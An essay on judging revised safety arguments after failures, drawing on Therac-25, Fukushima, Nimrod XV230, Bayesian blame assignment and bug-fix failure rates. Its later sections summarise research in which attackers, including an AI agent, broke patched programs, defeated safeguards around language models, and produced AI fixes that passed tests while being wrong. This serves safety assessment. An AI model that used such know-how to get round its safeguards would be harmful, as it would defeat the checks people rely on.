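# How much trust a revised safety argument deserves after its earlier version failed

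## What a revised safety argument is, and why its first failure matters

A safety argument is the reasoning and evidence offered to show that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Developers of reactors, aircraft, medical devices and, more recently, AI models produce such arguments, and regulators, customers and the developers' own managers rely on them when deciding whether to use a system. An argument can fail because an accident happens that the developers had called impossible, or because a reviewer finds a mistake. The developers then repair the argument, the system or both, and ask for trust again. Those who rely on the argument have to decide how much to trust the new version before it has a track record. People put too much trust in the revised argument for the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s.

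### The Therac-25 overdoses

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a Canadian state company, installed eleven Therac-25s in the United States and Canada. The machine treated tumours with either electrons or X-rays. X-ray treatment needed about a hundred times the beam current of electron treatment, because a metal filter absorbed much of the beam before it reached the patient. A rotating turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path for each mode, and if the beam came on with the turntable in the wrong place, the patient could receive an enormous dose. Earlier machines guarded against this with hardware interlocks, devices that physically prevent the beam from firing, but the Therac-25 relied mostly on software.

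*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) documents six massive radiation overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. The second happened in Hamilton, Ontario, on 26 July 1985. The Therac-25 stopped after five seconds and displayed "no dose", so the operator pressed the key to proceed, and pressed it again each time the machine stopped. A technician from AECL, the manufacturer, later estimated that the patient had received between 13,000 and 17,000 rads, compared with about 200 in a typical single treatment.

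AECL's engineers could not reproduce the malfunction. They suspected one of the three microswitches that signalled the turntable's position to the computer. While investigating, they found that a single failed switch could make the position signal ambiguous, so they redesigned the mechanism to tolerate one failed switch and added a software check that the turntable was moving. In September 1985 the company told hospitals that the hazard rate had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude", a factor of 100,000. In its final incident report to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), it conceded that it "cannot be firm on the exact cause of the accident".

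A machine's total hazard is roughly the sum of the hazards from every route to an accident, so a repair that closes one route leaves the others unchanged. If bad switches had made up nine tenths of the danger, a perfect switch would have made the Therac-25 ten times safer. For the whole machine to become 100,000 times safer, as AECL was asking its customers to accept, bad switches had to make up at least 99.999% of the danger, and AECL could not say for certain that a switch had caused even the one overdose. The 100,000 figure may have been defensible for the switch assembly alone. Leveson and Turner guess that AECL combined the microswitch's failure probability with those of other interlocks, and they object that such calculations leave out whatever is hard to quantify, which here meant the software.

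In December 1985 a woman in Yakima, Washington, developed a striped reddening on her hip after treatment on a Therac-25 that AECL had modified three months earlier. Hospital staff looked for causes and X-rayed her heating pad, but its wires did not match the stripes. AECL wrote back that no malfunction of the machine could have caused the injury. Two patients in Tyler, Texas, received overdoses in March and April 1986, and both died. A sixth patient received an overdose at Yakima in January 1987 and died that April.

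At Tyler, an operator who corrected the treatment mode within about eight seconds could leave the machine set partly for X-rays and partly for electrons. At Yakima in 1987, a counter rolled over to zero on every 256th pass through a routine, and the software then skipped its check of the turntable. Neither fault involved microswitches. Nobody can now establish what happened at Hamilton, but Leveson and Turner think a software error is the more likely cause, and an FDA official suspected the same fault as in the last Yakima overdose.

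The machine in that last accident had not yet received the changes AECL devised after the Tyler accidents, and an AECL manager said those changes would have prevented it. The accident is therefore evidence against the 1985 repair and the stopgap instructions of 1986, but much weaker evidence against the fuller plan that the FDA was still reviewing.

### Claim, argument and evidence

AECL's assurances were scattered across a technical analysis, letters and telephone calls. A safety case instead presents a structured, documented argument that a particular system is safe in a particular setting. The practice developed in the nuclear industry. *Safety Cases* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, 2021) traces it to the 1950s, while *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates its formal introduction in Britain to 1965. It has since spread to AI, where Anthropic and Google DeepMind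 both provide for safety cases in their safety frameworks.

A common way to lay out a safety case is to separate its claims, evidence and arguments. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about the system, evidence as a trustworthy fact (such as a test result), and an argument as the rule that connects the evidence to the claim.

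Suppose a developer claims that its model cannot break into a company's network without expert help. Its evidence is an evaluation, a test of what the model can do or tends to do, in which the model attempted forty practice intrusions and completed none. The safety argument has to connect this result to the claim, perhaps on the grounds that the practice intrusions were no harder than a real one and that the testers got the model to perform as well as an attacker would. The argument also depends on a threat model, a statement of which harms the developer considered and how they could come about. Here the threat model covers a novice working with one copy of the model. If a novice can break in by running fifty copies together, the claim is false even if the evaluation had no flaws.

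People who write safety arguments tend to leave out the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise an AI safety case template for resting the claim that there is no risk of novel cyberattack directly on evidence. When such a claim fails, nobody can tell which inference was wrong, because none was written down.

Writing everything out does not make a system safe, so a revision deserves no extra trust just for being better formatted. Habli and colleagues found very little research on whether safety cases improve safety, and they take seriously the objection that people who set out to argue for safety will notice mainly what supports their argument.

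### What counts as a failure, and what authors do about it

From here on, a failure means any event or finding that shows a claim or a step of the safety argument to be wrong, whether or not it hurt anyone. Accidents and near misses both count. The further turntable incidents that the Hamilton clinic's lawyer reported to AECL in January 1986 arguably count too.

A safety argument fails when one of its assumptions is false, even if nobody has been harmed yet. AECL's safety analysis of March 1983 left out remaining programming errors on the ground that extensive testing had reduced them, and it put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹ without giving a reason. That argument had already failed two years before the first overdose, but nobody had noticed. An argument also fails when its predictions are wrong. A claimed 100,000-fold improvement in safety should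 have made another overdose within three months very unlikely, but one occurred. Reviewers can also find gaps in an argument. In 1987 a new safety analysis found four potentially hazardous subsystems that the fourth revision of AECL's corrective plan did not cover.

A revision changes the argument, the system it describes, or both in response to a failure. Routine updates are not revisions in this sense. Lee and colleagues argue that AI safety cases need continual updating even without a failure, because developers discover a model's capabilities after training it and outside suppliers may alter a model without notice. There are five main kinds of revision, and AECL made revisions of each kind.

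| Kind of revision | Therac-25 example | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting an input | An FDA reviewer noticed that AECL's test data contradicted the fix they were meant to support. AECL blamed a wrongly completed form and promised a correct one. | Whether the same process produced other wrong inputs |
| Repairing the system | AECL gave the counter behind the 1987 overdose a fixed value, so that it could no longer roll over to zero. | Other faults of the same sort, and new ones that the repair introduces |
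| Replacing a step of reasoning | The case for the machine came to rest on hardware that would cut the beam even if the software erred. | The new step, here the reliability of that hardware |
| Narrowing the claim | After Tyler, AECL told hospitals to disable the cursor-up key and re-enter any wrong prescription from the start. | Whether users keep to the limit, and what dangers remain inside it |
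| Reinterpreting the evidence | AECL's engineers suggested that an electrical problem had injured the first Tyler patient. | The whole of the original claim, since neither machine nor argument has changed |

Reinterpretation takes the least work of these and is sometimes correct, so it should be tested separately. At Tyler, an independent engineering firm tested the explanation that the machine had given the patient an electric shock. The firm found no grounding fault and concluded that the machine did not appear capable of giving a patient a shock. That result should have made an overdose look more likely. But the hospital, having found the machine's calibration satisfactory, put it back into service on 7 April 1986. Four days later, a second patient there received an overdose.

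AECL's most valuable change was replacing a step in its reasoning, but it came late. An independent consultant had recommended a separate turntable sensor in September 1985, and Canada's radiation regulator asked for one that November. AECL included it only in 1987, along with a hardware circuit to stop the beam after a single excessive pulse. Ed Miller of the FDA then wrote that the agency could not be certain it had found every software problem, but was confident that the new safety features would prevent catastrophic consequences. This argument is more modest than AECL's earlier ones and much better, because it can still hold if another bug is found.

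### Two questions that are easy to confuse

Is the system safe? Does this argument show that it is? The answers can come apart in both directions.

The Therac-20, an older sister machine, contained the same software error that killed the Tyler patients. At the University of Chicago, where students practised on one, the error blew fuses and tripped breakers whenever a new class edited prescriptions in odd ways. It endangered no patient, because independent protective circuits kept the beam off. An argument that the Therac-20 was safe because its software was sound would therefore have reached a true conclusion from a false premise. AECL's claim that the Therac-25's new mechanism could tolerate a failed switch may well have been true after September 1985, but the machine could still kill patients.

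A failure always damages the safety argument, by definition. How far it should lower one's estimate of the system's safety depends on what else supports that estimate. A good repair may make the system safer without strengthening the argument for its safety. An FDA director made this distinction in an internal memorandum of February 1987, quoted by Leveson and Turner. The director thought that AECL's plan could reasonably be expected to correct the faults behind the Tyler accidents, but that the FDA could not say it was confident about the safety of the entire system.

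### Why the accident cannot vouch for the repair

A revised argument contains more information than the original. Its authors know about at least one thing that can go wrong and have presumably dealt with it, so the revision ought to deserve more trust than the first version did. But the first failure can't serve as an independent test of the revision, because the authors already knew the outcome when they wrote it.

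If the people revising a safety argument would have kept adjusting it until it accounted for the accident, the finished version will account for the accident whether the revision is right or wrong. Because agreement is almost certain in both cases, it gives no reason to think the revision is right rather than wrong. For example, AECL's microswitch theory and the software theory that later replaced it both agreed with the Hamilton overdose.

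Agreement of this sort, between a revised argument and events already known when it was revised, is retrospective fit. A prospective record consists of the results of predictions that the authors fixed before anyone knew the outcomes, counted from the date of the revision. An old accident can still lead to new tests. After the second Tyler overdose, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator until they could produce the malfunction at will by editing quickly. AECL tried to reproduce it and failed, then succeeded after Hager told them that speed was essential. A prediction from Hager's explanation had come true on another machine. The microswitch theory never passed a test of that kind. Even so, Hager's success established only what had gone wrong at Tyler, and left open what else might go wrong.

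A prospective record also needs people who would recognise a failure. The record of the 1985 repair at Yakima began on 6 September and should have shown an overdose by the end of December. It did not, because the staff believed the claim that the repair had worked, which discouraged them from collecting evidence against it. Leveson and Turner report their physicist's later explanation: with such an improvement in safety, "we did not believe that there could have been any accelerator malfunction".

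Anyone judging a revised safety argument therefore has to make a series of decisions, each building on the last. They first decide whether the failure affects only a supporting assumption or also the main claim. They then decide what starting level of trust is reasonable, given how often similar repairs have failed. Next they consider whether the authors merely fitted the revision to the failure and, if the system is an AI model, whether the revised evaluations and risk reports offer anything more. The authors then have to commit to predictions, and the person judging them has to decide how much each result will raise or lower trust. What may run in the meantime depends on all of these answers, but in practice it has to be decided first. Most Therac-25 hospitals went on treating patients while AECL revised its plans. The American and Canadian authorities did not have the company advise against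 routine use until February 1987, after the sixth overdose, and that advice stood until August.

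## Working out what the failure discredits

The Hamilton overdose fitted both the microswitch theory and the software theory, so it could not show which was right. Philosophers of science call this the Duhem problem, after the French physicist Pierre Duhem. A claim seldom yields a prediction without further assumptions, called auxiliary assumptions. If the prediction fails, either the claim or at least one of these assumptions is false, but the failure does not show which.

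Downer (2013), in *Disowning Fukushima*, gives the example of an amateur scientist who boils water and reads 98°C on the thermometer. The amateur is right to blame the thermometer, which is far more likely to be wrong than physics is. Blaming an auxiliary assumption can also lead to a discovery, as Gershman (2019) shows with the case of Neptune. In the early nineteenth century, Uranus kept straying from the path that Newton's theory of gravity predicted. Astronomers kept the theory, gave up the assumption that they knew every planet, and found Neptune in 1846. When Mercury strayed too, they proposed another hidden planet, Vulcan, but there was no such planet and Newton's theory was wrong. Both proposals were reasonable, and astronomers could find out whether each was right only by looking for the planet.

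### How confidence decides where the blame falls

In 1979 the philosopher John Dorling applied Bayesian reasoning, the standard way to revise probabilities given new evidence, to Duhem's problem of deciding which assumption to blame for a failed prediction. He showed that the failure can leave a trusted theory almost as probable as before while making an auxiliary assumption very improbable.

Suppose the developer in the earlier example gives a probability of 0.9 to its main claim, that its model cannot break into a company's network without expert help. It also keeps records of which customers are security experts, and gives a probability of 0.6 to the assumption that these records are reliable. Then a customer listed as a novice uses the model to break into a network. This could not have happened if the main claim were true and the records reliable. Assume for now that the claim and the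 assumption are independent, meaning that the truth of one has no bearing on the truth of the other, and that the break-in was equally likely in each of the other three cases.

| Main claim | Records | Probability before the break-in | Probability after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Reliable | 0.54 | 0 |
| True | Unreliable | 0.36 | 0.78 |
| False | Reliable | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| False | Unreliable | 0.04 | 0.09 |

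The break-in eliminates the top row. The other three rows add up to 0.46, so dividing each by 0.46 gives the new probabilities. The main claim falls from 0.9 to 0.78, and the reliability of the records falls from 0.6 to 0.13. For an outsider who starts with 0.9 for the records and 0.6 for the main claim, the same arithmetic gives 0.78 for the records and 0.13 for the main claim. The developer and the outsider can therefore disagree about what the break-in discredits without either having reasoned badly.

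Authors who are sure of their main claim will therefore blame a detail, even if they are honest, and readers may learn little from their diagnosis beyond what the authors already believed. For this reason, Mayo objects in *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics* that the Bayesian treatment doesn't establish which hypothesis people ought to blame, and so doesn't solve the problem. She argues that scientists often do find out, by testing the auxiliary assumptions separately. The example supports her. If an audit shows that the records were reliable, the main claim is false, however sure of it the developer was. If it shows that they were unreliable, the probability of the main claim returns to 0.9.

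That return to 0.9 depends on the two assumptions made for convenience, and a reviewer should test both. One is that the break-in was equally likely in all the remaining cases. But if the model could help novices, thousands of them might try it, whereas only a few experts are likely to be in the records as novices. Suppose the break-in was ten times as likely if the main claim was false as if only the records were wrong. With the same starting probabilities, the probability of the main claim then falls to 0.26 instead of 0.78. Even a ratio of 3.6 would bring it down to one half.

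Philosophers disagree about this step. Michael Strevens, in *A Bayesian Treatment of Auxiliary Hypotheses* (2001), isolates the effect of learning only that the bundle is false, which gives the same result as the table. He sets aside other ways the evidence might bear on the main claim. For instance, a critic who doubted the main claim and had predicted the break-in would gain credibility from it. Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman replied in 2005 that this simplification is much stronger than it looks. *The Quine-Duhem Thesis*, which compares Dorling's model with Strevens's, also favors Dorling's. A reviewer has good reason to side with Strevens's critics, because the most informative thing about a failure is often how likely it was under each explanation.

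Whether the errors are independent matters most after the audit. Suppose one overworked team both evaluated the model and kept the records, which raises the chance of both being wrong from 0.04 to 0.08 and leaves the other starting probabilities unchanged. Finding that the records were unreliable would then bring the probability of the main claim back only to 0.8, because bad records are also evidence of a careless team. Authors who find a mistake and ask for all their old credibility back are assuming that the cause of the mistake did not affect the rest of their work.

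### An input, the argument or the process

Reviewers can place the blame at three levels: an input, the argument, or the process that produced them both.

A wrong input is a false number or fact in otherwise sound reasoning. The best evidence for this diagnosis is that the same argument would have predicted the failure if the input had been correct. The diagnosis is also stronger if the mistake had a cause that could not have affected the other inputs, such as one broken instrument.

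If a safety argument's inputs check out but its conclusion is still false, the argument itself is at fault. It may, for example, assume that an attacker will run only one copy of a model. Every other safety argument that makes the same assumption then needs checking, including those for systems that have never failed.

The fault is more likely to lie in the process if reviewers find several unrelated errors in one document, mistakes that a routine check would have caught, or warnings that nobody followed up. A hazard that nobody considered is especially worrying, because the people who missed it used the same methods to look for all the others. Suppose that a good process misses 1% of serious hazards and a poor one misses 20%, and that a reviewer is 90% sure a developer's process is good. Then an accident exposes a hazard that the developer missed. If every missed hazard was equally likely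 to cause an accident, the reviewer's confidence that the process is good should drop to 31%. The share of serious hazards that the reviewer expects the process to have missed should rise from about 3% to about 14%.

Every wrong input got past somebody, so a reviewer can always blame the process, but needs evidence that the process was at fault before doing so. Authors also need evidence if they want to blame only the input, which is easier for them.

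### Nuclear risk assessment after Fukushima

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. Before then, an often-cited estimate put the rate of severe accidents at one per reactor every 100,000 years. Downer, a sociologist, asks how the calculations behind such figures stayed credible after the accident, and finds four defences of them in what officials, experts and journalists wrote about it.

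Downer argues that deciding how large a disaster to plan for is part of assessing the risk. This answers the American Nuclear Society, which suggested that Fukushima "could actually be considered a 'success'" because the natural disaster was larger than the designers had planned for. Fukushima's reactors were an American design, still in use at 23 American plants, and successive regulators had reassessed the design with updated methods and declared it safe. This weakens the argument of those who accepted that the assessment had failed but thought the failure irrelevant elsewhere, because the reactors were old or the regulators Japanese. Excuses of this kind also have a poor history. Three years before the Chernobyl disaster, the head of safety at the International Atomic Energy Agency wrote that Chernobyl's type of reactor made a meltdown like the one at Three Mile Island "practically impossible".

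A different defence blames the operators and regulators for breaking the rules. Some of them did break rules, but Downer replies that people do so in every institution and that no set of rules covers every emergency. An assessment that assumes perfect obedience therefore contains an error, much as if it had miscounted earthquakes. (Boeing's safety argument for the 737 MAX similarly assumed that pilots would respond correctly within seconds.)

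The remaining defence, that the assessment was wrong but experts have found and fixed the error, matters most for revised safety arguments. Downer accepts that assessments improve in this way, but objects that nobody can tell by how much. Engineers' margins of error cover only the uncertainties they know about, and a hazard left out of the calculation can make the answer wrong by orders of magnitude. While regulators were redoing their tsunami calculations, an American flooding report's lead author claimed that a meltdown at the Oconee plant in South Carolina was almost certain if the dam above it failed. He estimated that a dam failure there was hundreds of times more probable than the tsunami that hit Japan.

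There is also a good case for trusting a repaired safety argument. Downer complains that experts cannot show their assessments to be free of error, but that is a high standard. People who rely on a safety argument need the risk to be low enough, and an argument with a few remaining errors can still show that. Removing a known fault lowers the risk unless the repair creates a new fault. In aviation, finding and fixing faults has worked extremely well. Downer attributes the reliability of modern airliners to lessons from billions of flights and thousands of accidents, and to manufacturers' restraint in changing their designs. *The Aviation Paradox* (Downer, 2016) explains why experts can know the reliability of airliners but not that of reactors. The response to Fukushima also went beyond revising the tsunami figure. The European Union announced a reassessment of all its nuclear plants, and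 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) found that its own assessments gave too little weight to threats to emergency generators.

This case is convincing for airliners but only partly convincing for reactors. Reactors have had few accidents to learn from, and the public will not accept as many as aviation needed. The NRC also licensed two new reactors in Georgia without a binding commitment to apply what it had learned from Fukushima, and its chairman voted against the licences for that reason.

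Repeating the defence weakens it further. After Windscale, Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, experts found reasons to treat each accident as an exception. In the break-in example, blaming the records once only slightly lowered the probability of the main claim. But suppose the developer blamed a new assumption after each further break-in, and that each assumption also had a starting probability of 0.6. The main claim's probability would fall to 0.59 after a second break-in, 0.37 after a third and 0.19 after a fourth, ignoring any successes in between. To stop the decline, the developer would have to prove separately that each blamed assumption was false.

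### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, XV230, a British Nimrod military reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and all fourteen people on board died. Leaking fuel had ignited on a hot-air duct in the fuselage. *Zen and Safety Cases* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) describes that part of the fuselage as one the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. Charles Haddon-Cave led the independent inquiry into the loss while he was a barrister, and its report was *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

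The danger had built up over twenty years. Hawker Siddeley fitted a hot-air duct to the Nimrod in about 1969. British Aerospace extended the hot-air system in about 1979 to supply an extra cooling pack, and added permanent equipment for air-to-air refuelling in about 1989. From 2001 to 2005, BAE Systems and a team at the Ministry of Defence prepared a safety case for the aircraft.

The safety case listed the risk of a fire at the duct as Hazard H73, but BAE never properly assessed it. Haddon-Cave found that BAE had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", H73 among them, while giving its customer the impression that the work was complete (executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*). The ministry's team then rated H73 "Tolerable", and QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off BAE's work without reading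 any of its reports. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* recounts that when a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod in November 2004, nobody considered what this meant for the rest of the fleet or the safety case.

The evidence supports blame at all three levels. The rating of H73 was a wrong input. Air Commodore George Baber, who had led the ministry's team, told the inquest that there had been mistakes in the hazard assessment, and Army Technology quotes him calling the placing of fuel couplings beside a hot pipe a "fundamental design flaw". The argument was bad too, because many of those involved assumed that the Nimrod must be "safe anyway" after thirty years of successful flying, although its permanent refuelling equipment was much newer than that. The process was also at fault. Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish"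 and traced part of the trouble to years of cuts and reorganisation at the ministry. Correcting the H73 rating alone would have left the other hazards open.

The repairs made straight after the accident were narrower. FlightGlobal reported that the Royal Air Force (RAF) limited how much fuel crews could take into the number one tank and stopped them using the hot-air pipe to the cooling pack. By late 2007 the ministry had accepted 21 of the 33 recommendations from the RAF's Board of Inquiry. On 5 November 2007, another Nimrod had a major fuel leak in mid-air and diverted to Kandahar. The RAF then suspended all air-to-air refuelling of Nimrods. Its engineers tried to reproduce the leak on the ground but had not succeeded by the time of the report.

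The November leak discredited one part of the revised argument much more than the other. An anonymous contributor to the forum thread *Nimrod Information* described a 2007 QinetiQ analysis that supported continued flying under the new limits. Another, in a thread also called *Nimrod Information*, wrote that any such report had lost its credibility with the leak. These are weak sources, but they show the disagreement well. The case for flying involved two claims, that fuel was unlikely to escape and that escaped fuel would not reach a hot duct. The leak was strong evidence against the first claim but hardly any against the second, and the aircraft did land. QinetiQ's role in approving the earlier safety case gave the sceptic a better reason for doubt, although the full extent of that role became public only with Haddon-Cave's report.

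Switching off the hot air was also the better repair because it did not depend on knowing where the fuel had come from. Haddon-Cave had no doubt about the ignition source but considered three possible sources of fuel. He thought an overflow during refuelling was the most likely, followed by a leaking coupling, with a coupling damaged by hot air much less likely. BAE said the cause "will never finally be determined", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. A limit on the number one tank could help only against an overflow, but with no hot duct for the fuel to touch, the crew were safer wherever it had come from.

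Serious repair of the process took three years to begin. Haddon-Cave judged the military's whole safety case regime "ineffective and wasteful", which cast doubt on the safety cases for other aircraft but did not show that any of those aircraft was dangerous. He recommended bringing the work in-house and renaming the documents "Risk Cases". UK Parliament's *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement* (2009) records the government's response that December, which included a new military aviation authority. Despite his criticism of the regime, Haddon-Cave rejected the coroner's recommendation to ground the Nimrod fleet until certain repairs were complete, and said he had seen nothing since the accident that called for an urgent warning about its airworthiness.

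### Questions to put to a diagnosis

A reviewer who receives a diagnosis along with a revised safety argument can ask its authors:

- What other explanations fit the failure, and how likely was the failure under each of them? If the authors considered only one, they have probably reported their prior confidence.
- What evidence, apart from the failure itself, shows that the blamed part was at fault? Fritz Hager could produce the Tyler malfunction at will, whereas the RAF could not reproduce its 2007 leak.
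- Would someone who had doubted the main claim from the start accept the same diagnosis?
- Who produced the part that failed, and what else in the argument did they produce or approve?
- Had anyone listed the hazard beforehand? If so, the reviewer should ask who decided that it was tolerable, and on what evidence. If not, someone independent should have searched for other missing hazards and should be able to report what they found.
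- Will the repair still work if the diagnosis turns out to be wrong? Explanations do change, as Anthropic's did after its incidents of 2026.
- How many earlier failures have the same authors put down to a detail, and in how many of those cases did anyone confirm it?

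## Setting a starting level of trust

Even a correct diagnosis can lead to a bad repair, so a reviewer needs to estimate the repair's chance of working before any results come in. A sensible first estimate comes from the base rate, meaning how often similar repairs have failed. If one in five failed, the reviewer can start with a probability of 0.8 that this one works, then adjust for how it differs from those earlier repairs.

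Nobody appears to have counted how often revised safety arguments fail, although psychologists in the Many Labs 5 project tested whether revised versions of failed replications did any better. Software developers keep detailed records of bugs and fixes, and researchers have searched these for fixes that went wrong. Every fix in those records followed a failure, so a reviewer who uses them to set a starting level of trust should not lower it again merely because the first version of the argument failed.

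A revised safety argument deserves somewhat less trust than these counts suggest. A fix works if it removes the reported fault without causing new problems, but the argument holds only if everything else it relies on is also true, as AECL's microswitch repair showed.

### How often developers' fixes fail

Yin, Yuan and colleagues (2011), in *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?*, sampled fixes to bugs found after release in large operating systems, including Linux, FreeBSD and a commercial system. At least 14.8% to 24.4% of the fixes were wrong and affected users. The highest rate, 39%, was for fixes to concurrency bugs, which occur when parts of a program running at the same time interfere with each other. Developers who had never touched the files involved made 27% of the wrong fixes, but this would show that their fixes were less reliable only if they made a smaller share of the correct ones.

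According to *Incorrect bug fixes* (2011), a blog post on the research, almost half of the wrong fixes could cause crashes, hangs, corrupted data or security problems. It attributes the wrong fixes to tight deadlines and to developers focusing on the bug in front of them, often without checking for other places that need the same fix.

A different method gives lower numbers. Gu, Barr and colleagues (2010), in *Has the Bug Really Been Fixed?*, read the comments on bugs that developers had closed and later reopened to find out why. In Ant, a tool for building software, developers had reopened 7.25% of bugs, and 66% of those reopenings were due to a bad fix. Just under 5% of all Ant bugs were therefore reopened because of a bad fix, and the same arithmetic gives 3% to 4% for two other projects. The paper's headline figure is higher, at 9%, because it comes from the wider Apache database and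 includes duplicate reports. Gu and colleagues say their method undercounts bad fixes, since a fix can be bad without anyone reopening the bug.

Researchers can also count the bugs that needed more than one fix. In 2012, Park and colleagues found that 22.5% to 32.8% of bugs in three open-source projects needed more than one. An, Khomh and Adams (2014), in *Supplementary Bug Fixes vs. Re-opened Bugs*, found 10.3% to 26.9% in five projects. Some of these extra fixes were planned instalments rather than second attempts, so the true failure rate is probably lower.

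A failure rate of 15% to 25% is a reasonable starting point for an ordinary fix by an experienced developer. Yin and colleagues' method deserves the most weight because they judged the fixes directly instead of relying on what developers did afterwards.

### Fixes written by AI

Much of the evidence on AI-written fixes comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from Python projects. The benchmark accepts a fix if it passes some of the tests that the project's developers wrote. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) ran all of the developers' tests on accepted fixes from three AI tools. On average, 7.8% of the fixes failed. They then generated new tests to compare each AI fix with the human one, and found that 29.6% behaved differently.

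A different fix is not necessarily wrong. The team inspected 77 such fixes by hand and found that 22 were certainly wrong and 4 were correct. They could not settle the other 51. From the certain cases, they estimated that 11.0% of the accepted fixes were wrong. If all the unsettled ones were wrong too, the figure would be about 30%.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) had four project maintainers review 296 AI-written changes. They would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the tests. But they accepted only 68% of a set of human-written changes that their projects had adopted, so METR adjusted for this. Some rejections were for poor style, so the failure rate that matters for safety is below one half.

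Tools from 2024 and 2025 produced these fixes. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven newer AI agents on 213 security flaws. The best three stopped the one known crash in over 97% of tasks. Their success rate fell to between 75% and 82% when the patches were tested on several related inputs, and to about half when the program also had to keep working normally. Half is too low an estimate for AI fixes in general, because the study selected flaws whose cause was away from where the program crashed. The drop is more informative than any of the three scores, because the same patches were tested each time. The 97% measures retrospective fit, since the agents could see the known crash when they wrote the patches.

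### Why published rates can be too low or too high

Researchers can count only the failures that somebody has noticed. In *P2Patch*, Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues (2026) assembled 101 published security flaws and found that the official fixes for 40 of them left gaps. The sample was hand-picked, so 40% is not a general rate. Developers later closed 14 of the gaps, one of them nine and a half years after the original fix, which would have counted as a success until then.

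A reviewer can make a rough correction by dividing the observed failure rate by the share of failures that people notice. If 15% of repairs are known to have failed and people notice only three in five failures, the real rate is 25%. Poor records also lower the observed rate. In An and colleagues' study, WebKit's rate of 10.3% is lower than the other projects' rates partly because many of its log entries could not be matched to a bug.

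Other biases make repairs look worse than they are. OpenAI points out in *Separating signal from noise* that developers often write tests to check one particular solution, so the tests can reject good fixes. Researchers also prefer difficult cases, and people write about repairs that failed more often than about repairs that held. *VulnRepairEval* (2025) names incomplete security fixes in PyYAML, Pillow and Django, three widely used Python packages. Examples like these show that bad fixes happen in well-run projects, but calculating how often would require knowing how many fixes those projects made.

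Some much-quoted figures from Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for unknown security flaws, are easy to misread in the same way. Of the 24 flaws it counted that attackers were found exploiting in 2020 before a fix was available, 6 were close relatives of flaws already made public. In 2022 the count was 17 out of 41. These are shares of exploited flaws, so they don't measure how often patches fail. Software makers issue thousands of security patches a year, and a few bad ones could account for all 17. The figures do show that attackers find it worthwhile to return to supposedly fixed flaws.

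### Repairs that face an adversary

Accidents happen more or less at random, whereas an attacker looks for whatever a repair missed. Suppose a repair closes 99% of the ways to trigger a fault. Someone who tries one of those ways by accident has a 1% chance of causing harm. An attacker who tries 300 of them at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one that still works, and a skilled attacker needs far fewer attempts because the repair gives clues to what its designers overlooked.

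Iranmanesh and colleagues measured this directly. One AI agent patched 99 of the study's 101 flaws, and a second agent then attacked each patched program. The attacker broke through 41 patches that had already stopped the original attack. The first agent then repaired those programs and the second attacked again, for up to four rounds. The attacker succeeded 41%, 37%, 53% and 50% of the time in successive rounds. Only 15 and 8 programs reached the last two rounds, so those figures are rough, but there is no sign that the repairs were getting harder to beat. Some of the successes may have been the same attack in a new form, and the main experiment used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that is less capable than newer ones. A better model should write better patches, but attackers can use it too.

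A reviewer could reasonably start about ten percentage points higher for a repair that outsiders have already tried to break. The team held back a set of attacks that neither agent had seen, all of which the official fixes stopped. Patches written in a single pass stopped all of them in 65 of the 101 cases, and patches that had been through the rounds of attack and repair did so in 76.

Defences for machine-learning models have a much worse record. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences against inputs crafted to fool a model, and broke six completely and one partly. Tramèr and colleagues (2020) broke all thirteen they examined, even though the inventors had tried to test them against attacks tailored to each defence. Nasr and colleagues (2025) got past all twelve language-model defences they examined, most of them more than 90% of the time. For most of those twelve, the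 original papers had reported almost no successful attacks.

In total, researchers broke 32 of the 34 defences at least in part. They chose their targets and worked hard on them, and a defence that experts can break may still stop most people. Even so, a claim that a repaired safeguard will withstand a determined attacker deserves very little trust at first.

### Choosing the comparison class

The starting figure depends heavily on which past repairs the reviewer compares the new one with. Suppose the developer whose model helped a customer break into a network responds by training the model to refuse such requests. This repair would start at about 0.8 if the reviewer compares it with ordinary software fixes, but at 2 in 34, or about 0.06, if the reviewer compares it with defences that people try to get around.

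Neither comparison fits exactly. The developer's claim was about novices, who are less able than the researchers who broke those defences, but novices can copy a method once an expert has published it. A reviewer who gives the two comparisons equal weight gets 0.43. The range is more useful than that average, which hides the gap between the two figures, and the entire gap depends on whether expert methods will reach novices. If the decision would be the same at 0.06 and at 0.8, the reviewer can stop there. Otherwise, the reviewer should investigate whether those methods will reach novices.

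The best comparison is with repairs that would fail for the same reasons as the new one. Being in the same industry matters less than whether someone will try to defeat the repair and whether its developers tested it on anything besides the original failure. A narrower class of repairs usually fits better but contains fewer cases, and a failure rate based on eight programs could easily be wrong by thirty percentage points.

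Someone other than the authors should choose the reference class, since authors can nearly always find one that favors their argument. In 1985 AECL would naturally have compared its new switch mechanism with other mechanical repairs. But the fault that killed the two patients at Tyler was a concurrency bug, a kind that operating-system developers fixed wrongly 39% of the time.

### When doubt about the argument outweighs the stated risk

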